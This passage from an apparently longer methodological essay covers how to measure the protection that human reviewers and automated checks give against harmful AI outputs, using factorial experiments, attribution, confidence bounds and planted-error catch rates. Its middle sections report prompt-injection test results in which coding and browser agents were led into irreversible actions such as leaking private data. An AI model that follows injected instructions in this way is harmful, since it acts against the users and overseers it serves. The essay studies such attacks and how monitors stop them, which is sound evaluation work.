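The state could prevent regression to the mean by using separate data for its decision and for the baseline. After a system passes on its first 250 patients, physicians would review a second group in advance, and the study would use only the second group as the "before" period. Better still, physicians could keep reviewing a random half of the cases in advance, which would also control for changes in the drugs, the software and the patients.

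A fixed schedule for reducing review also helps. Nolla Health began offering AI-written acne prescriptions in Utah on 5 October. HealthDay reports that a physician reviews them in advance for the first 100 patients, weekly after the fact for the next 400, and then in monthly spot-checks of at least 10%. Two other new pilots, by contrast, need written approval before they reduce human oversight. If Nolla's schedule really depends only on the number of patients, a run of lucky early results can't bring the change forward, and a researcher could compare the last patients before the hundredth with the first ones after it. But the pilot covers only creams and gels whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a researcher could learn from so few patients how often physicians disagree with the AI, though hardly anything about serious harm.

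## Varying the model and the reader in one experiment

A hospital that wants to adopt a newer model and stop reviewing its output can't learn what will happen from a study of the old model. It needs a factorial experiment, which tests each model both with and without readers on the same tasks.

Two models, each with read and unread outputs, give four combinations, or cells. The researcher sends both models the same requests, and software then randomly assigns each output to a reader or to the unread group. For models A and B from the two-model example, the harms per 1,000 outputs would be as follows.

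| | Unread | Read | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| B minus A | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The unread column shows how the models differ in safety without readers, and each of the first two rows shows how much protection readers provide for one model. The 8 in the bottom right corner is the interaction, which is how much that protection changes when the model changes.

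Readers shouldn't know which model wrote an output. But if one queue mixes outputs from both models, model B's frequent mistakes keep readers alert, so they may catch more of model A's mistakes than they would in a clinic that uses only model A. Giving each reader a single model for a week at a time avoids this.

Two models can be equally reliable alone and still need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audit questions about patient records, and sent an answer to human review when the system's stated confidence was low. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in only 29.6%, probably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. The calculation assumes a success rate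 for the human reviewers, so it provides evidence of how well the models select cases for review, but little evidence of how well people correct them.

### Why safety has no fixed split between model and reader

Suppose a company moves from model B without readers (10 harms per 1,000 outputs) to model A with readers (1 harm). The share of the improvement due to the model depends on which change comes first, and both orders give a correct calculation. If the company changes the model first, that prevents 8 harms and the readers then prevent 1, so the model accounts for 89% of the improvement. If it hires the readers first, they prevent all 9 harms and the new model accounts for none of the improvement.

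Averaging over the two orders attributes 4 of the 9 harms (44%) to the model and 5 (56%) to the readers. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The shares always add up to 100%, but they are only a convention for dividing credit. If the company treated the readers' 5 as a forecast, it would expect dismissing model A's readers to add 5 harms per 1,000, when it would actually add 1.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases that have several causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the percentages attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%, and proposes weights that sum to 100%. In the example, changing the model alone would prevent 80% of the harm that model B causes when no one reads its output, and adding readers alone would prevent 90%. These add up to 170%, but both measures together would prevent only 90%.

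The size of an interaction also depends on whether we measure protection in absolute or relative terms. If two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one always varies with the other on at least one of these scales, according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. *Annual Research Review* warns, in a discussion of developmental disorders, that even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale.

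Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out research projects on survey data. In 80 of the runs, they varied two safeguards: whether a human had to approve the work at three points, and whether fixed code processed the data instead of code that the model wrote. Three experts then looked for critical defects without knowing which safeguards each run had used.

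| | Failed with human approval | Failed without it | Prevented by the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% | 15 points (43% of failures) |
| The model's own code | 45% | 70% | 25 points (36% of failures) |

The humans prevented more failures in absolute terms when the model wrote its own code, but a slightly larger share of failures with fixed code. Removing both safeguards added 50 points to the failure rate, more than the 15 and 25 from removing each alone, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a possible sign that the safeguards complement each other. On the absolute scale, it suggests the opposite, because each safeguard prevented more failures when the other was missing. But with 20 runs per cell, the difference between 25 and 15 points has a 95% interval from about −30 to +50, and Zhu and colleagues call the interaction exploratory.

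In the study's main experiment, 72% of runs failed without the safeguards and 16% failed with them. The two versions differed in both the human approval and the code, so we can't attribute the whole 56-point drop to the humans. In addition, a run counted as a failure only if approved or advanced work had a critical defect, so a human could lower the failure rate just by rejecting papers.

Publishing all the cells lets anyone calculate the effect on either scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guideline, describes such a layout for separate and joint effects.

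### A software check in place of the reader

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran a test for Anthropic that had a similar structure but used software checks instead of people. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an action that would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking private data. The table gives the success rates that Anthropic published in its August announcement about auto mode.

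| | No check | Automatic check | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% | 13.20 points (69%) |
| Recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% | 0.09 points (100%) |

The announcement doesn't give the number of successful attacks in each cell, but the rates fit 137 and 42 out of 720 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 2 out of 2,160 for three Claude models without the check. If those counts are right, the 100% in the last row is based on two successful attacks. Even if Anthropic's check did nothing, both would have fallen in the group without it about a quarter of the time.

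The rows differ in more than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex with OpenAI's check, at "max" reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran in Claude Code with Anthropic's check, at "high" effort. The difference between the rows therefore reflects the model, coding tool, check and effort setting together. A full factorial experiment would have tested each model with each check. Comparisons within a row are easier to interpret because the model and the scenarios stay the same.

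It's unclear whether the choice of attacks favoured Anthropic. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and used attacks optimised against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. Those attacks might work better on other Claude models than on OpenAI's. But attack success rates clearly depend on the attacks used. In OpenAI's own tests with malicious instructions hidden in content, an average of 3.77% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI had also released a new version of its check about a week before Anthropic published.

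The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on its safety tests of that model, has a better example of the design. Anthropic tested four Claude models against attacks in 129 browser environments, ten times in each, with the same product and the same check (auto mode). These are the rates for the models with extended thinking.

| Model | No added safeguards | Auto mode | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
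| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 31.4 points |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 29.7 points |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 3.7 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 0.9 points |

Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 34 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. With auto mode, the four models were nearly indistinguishable. The ranking of the models also depends on the task. In coding environments without safeguards, Mythos 5 (0.45%) was slightly more robust than Opus 5 (0.56%), but eight times as vulnerable in the browser.

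An earlier browser test by Anthropic compared four older models with and without a set of improved safeguards. The safeguards lowered the success rate from 13.8% to 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5. Across the four models, the absolute reduction ranged from 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points, while the relative reduction ranged only from 80% to 86%. For a check that behaves like this, the relative reduction is a better basis for predicting its effect on a new model. An experiment with human readers would be needed to find out whether the same is true of them.

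### What zero successes in 720 attempts can establish

A true success rate of *p* produces no successes in *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 720 attempts the bound is about 0.42%, more than four times the 0.09% that the Claude models averaged without the check. Even if the check did nothing, we would expect no successes in 720 attempts about half the time. If all three Claude models had 720 attempts each, the bound for the combined 2,160 is 0.14%, still above 0.09%. So the test can't establish that the check added anything for these models. It doesn't show that the check is useless either, and the browser results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are strong evidence that it stops attacks when there are more to stop.

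The bound of 0.42% is too optimistic because it treats ten repeats of one scenario as independent attempts. An agent that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, which is why Chatrath and colleagues treat repeated runs of the same task as one case. If all ten repeats of a scenario always had the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 4.1%.

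The system card shows how strong this clustering can be. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its graphical interface, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in a single scenario out of 14. In the browser test of Opus 5, the 48 successes came from 11 of the 129 environments. If the successes had been independent, about 40 environments would have had at least one.

Statisticians often correct for clustering with the formula

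effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between repeats. Spreading the 48 browser successes evenly over the 11 environments gives a ρ of about 0.35, and any less even spread gives a higher value. If the repeats in Trajectory Labs's test were equally correlated, its 720 attempts would be worth about 170 independent ones, and the upper bound would be roughly 1.7%. More scenarios with fewer repeats would have given a tighter bound for the same number of attempts.

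These bounds apply only to the attacks tested. Anthropic warns in the system card that a fixed set of known attacks can give false reassurance, since a model may resist them and still be vulnerable to new ones.

### How many outputs a factorial experiment needs

Serious harms from ordinary use may be much rarer than these attacks. By the sample-size formula for the randomised trial, distinguishing 2 harms per 10,000 outputs from 1 per 10,000 with 80% power takes

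7.84 × (0.0002 × 0.9998 + 0.0001 × 0.9999) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

outputs per arm. Two models with and without readers would take about 940,000 in total, half of which people would have to read.

A factorial experiment reduces the work somewhat because every output counts in two comparisons, one between models and one between reading and not reading. But it does so only for estimating the average effect of reading over both models. For A and B that average is 5 harms per 1,000, which differs from the protection for each model.

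Detecting an interaction usually takes much more data than detecting protection itself. If readers catch 90% of the dangerous outputs from both model B and a slightly safer model that produces 8 per 1,000, protection is 9 per 1,000 for model B and 7.2 for the safer model. Detecting model B's protection takes about 1,060 outputs per group, but detecting the difference of 1.8 takes about 47,500 per cell. Most companies could therefore show that their readers prevent harm long before they had enough data to tell which of two similar models the readers protect against more.

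### Severity scores and near misses

A researcher who can't collect 235,000 outputs per arm could count something more common than serious harm, such as near misses (for example, commands that would have deleted important files if there had been no backup). If near misses are 50 times as common as serious harms, and readers again halve the rate, she has to distinguish 100 per 10,000 from 50 per 10,000, which takes only about 4,700 outputs per arm.

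This assumes that readers prevent the same share of near misses as of serious harms, which may be false. Suppose readers halve the near misses by catching commands that name the wrong folder, while the serious harms come from correct-looking changes to production databases. The readers then prevent no serious harm, but we would conclude from the study that they prevent half of it.

The definition of a near miss also has to be the same with and without readers. If the researcher counts every command that a reader blocks as a near miss, careful readers will seem to increase the danger. She should count only the dangerous commands that get past the reader.

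Scoring the severity of harm in each session, as Anthropic does on a scale from 0 to 10, uses more information than a yes-or-no count of disasters. But averaging the scores counts ten harms of severity 1 as equal to one of severity 10, such as the leak of a company's entire source code. Comparing the groups separately at each severity level avoids this. In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, auto mode had less unintended harm than manual approval at every level tested. This makes it more plausible that milder harms can substitute for severe ones in that sample, though the unknown flag rates affect every level. Chatrath and colleagues suggest setting a separate limit on the probability of a severe event, because an average success rate treats all failures alike.

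### Combining a base rate with a catch rate

Instead of filling all four cells directly, a researcher can combine two cheaper studies of each model. Shadow scoring of unread drafts gives the base rate, and planted errors give the catch rate. Suppose scorers find 20 dangerous drafts among 10,000, and readers catch 60 of 150 planted errors (40%). If every dangerous draft counts as one harm, the estimated protection is

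0.002 × 0.40 = 0.0008,

or 8 harms per 10,000 drafts.

Both numbers are uncertain, and the uncertainties combine. When the two studies are independent, the relative standard error of the product is approximately

√[(1 − b)/x + (1 − c)/y],

where *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate, *x* the number of dangerous drafts found and *y* the number of planted errors caught. Here it is √(0.050 + 0.010) = 0.245. On a logarithmic scale, which keeps the lower limit above zero, the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 13 harms per 10,000.

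Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 20 dangerous drafts. Doubling the number of planted errors would leave the interval almost unchanged, while scoring another 10,000 drafts would narrow it to roughly 5.5 to 11.5. Any leftover money is therefore better spent on scoring more drafts.

It can be easier to ask how good the readers need to be, as Chatrath and colleagues do by calculating a break-even value, the lowest success rate of human review at which a system still meets its target. If a clinic accepts at most 10 harms per 10,000 drafts and the base rate is 20 per 10,000, its readers must catch 50% of dangerous drafts. If the base rate is instead at its one-sided 95% upper bound, about 29 per 10,000, they must catch 66%. The readers in the example catch 40% of planted errors, which is below both required rates.

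### When readers catch planted and natural errors at different rates

The product is wrong if the planted errors are easier or harder to catch than the model's own. Suppose half of the 150 planted errors were blatant and half subtle, but 16 of the model's 20 dangerous drafts contain subtle errors.

| Kind of error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | Natural errors per 10,000 | Prevented per 10,000 |
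|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 75 | 51 | 68% | 4 | 2.7 |
| Subtle | 75 | 9 | 12% | 16 | 1.9 |
| All | 150 | 60 | 40% | 20 | 4.6 |

Multiplying the overall rates gives 8 harms prevented per 10,000 drafts, but multiplying the rates within each kind of error and adding the results gives 4.6. The first calculation overstates protection by more than 70%, although both of its rates are correct for the errors they describe. For the same reason, multiplying a coding agent's base rate by the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would not give a valid estimate, because the testers saw only blatant commands.

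Sorting errors by kind works only if planted subtle errors are as hard to notice as natural ones. To check this, the researcher can have scorers look for natural errors in drafts that readers also see, then count how many of those errors the readers caught. If readers caught 5 of 20, they caught 25% of natural errors, compared with 40% of planted ones. But the 95% confidence interval for 5 of 20 runs from about 9% to 49%, so this check can detect only large differences unless the study is much bigger.

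Suppose the drafts contain 30 dangerous errors, but the scorers find only 20 and the readers never notice the other 10. The product can still give the correct protection, because readers prevent none of the harm from those 10 errors. But the clinic will underestimate the remaining harm by 10 per 10,000.

### Bounds when some harms stay unobserved

Some outcomes may be untraceable even in a randomised factorial experiment. Suppose a shop sends 1,000 refund decisions to an employee and lets another 1,000 take effect unread. A month later it can trace 900 decisions in each group, and finds 9 wrong payments among those the employee read and 45 among those left unread. Among the traced cases, that is 10 wrong payments per 1,000 decisions with reading and 50 without, so protection is 40 per 1,000.

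This estimate assumes that the untraced decisions went wrong as often as the traced ones in the same group. Without that assumption, anywhere from none to all of the 100 untraced decisions in each group could be wrong.

| Assumption about untraced decisions | Wrong payments, read | Wrong payments, unread | Protection per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rate as traced ones | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| At most three times that rate | 9 to 12 | 45 to 60 | 33 to 51 |
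| No assumption | 9 to 109 | 45 to 145 | −64 to 136 |

The lower limit on protection pairs the worst case for the read group with the best case for the unread group, and the upper limit does the reverse. Sampling error, which these limits don't include, widens the range further. Without any assumption about the rate, the shop can't tell whether its employee prevents wrong payments or causes them. If it assumes the rate is at most three times the traced rate, it can still conclude that he prevents them, and anyone who doubts this can say how much higher they think the rate might be.

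For rare harms, bounds that assume nothing about the missing outcomes are almost useless. If a model causes 1 recorded harm per 1,000 outputs, losing track of 1% of the outputs could hide up to 10 more per 1,000. It would then be better to choose some of the missing cases at random and make the effort needed to find out what happened to them.
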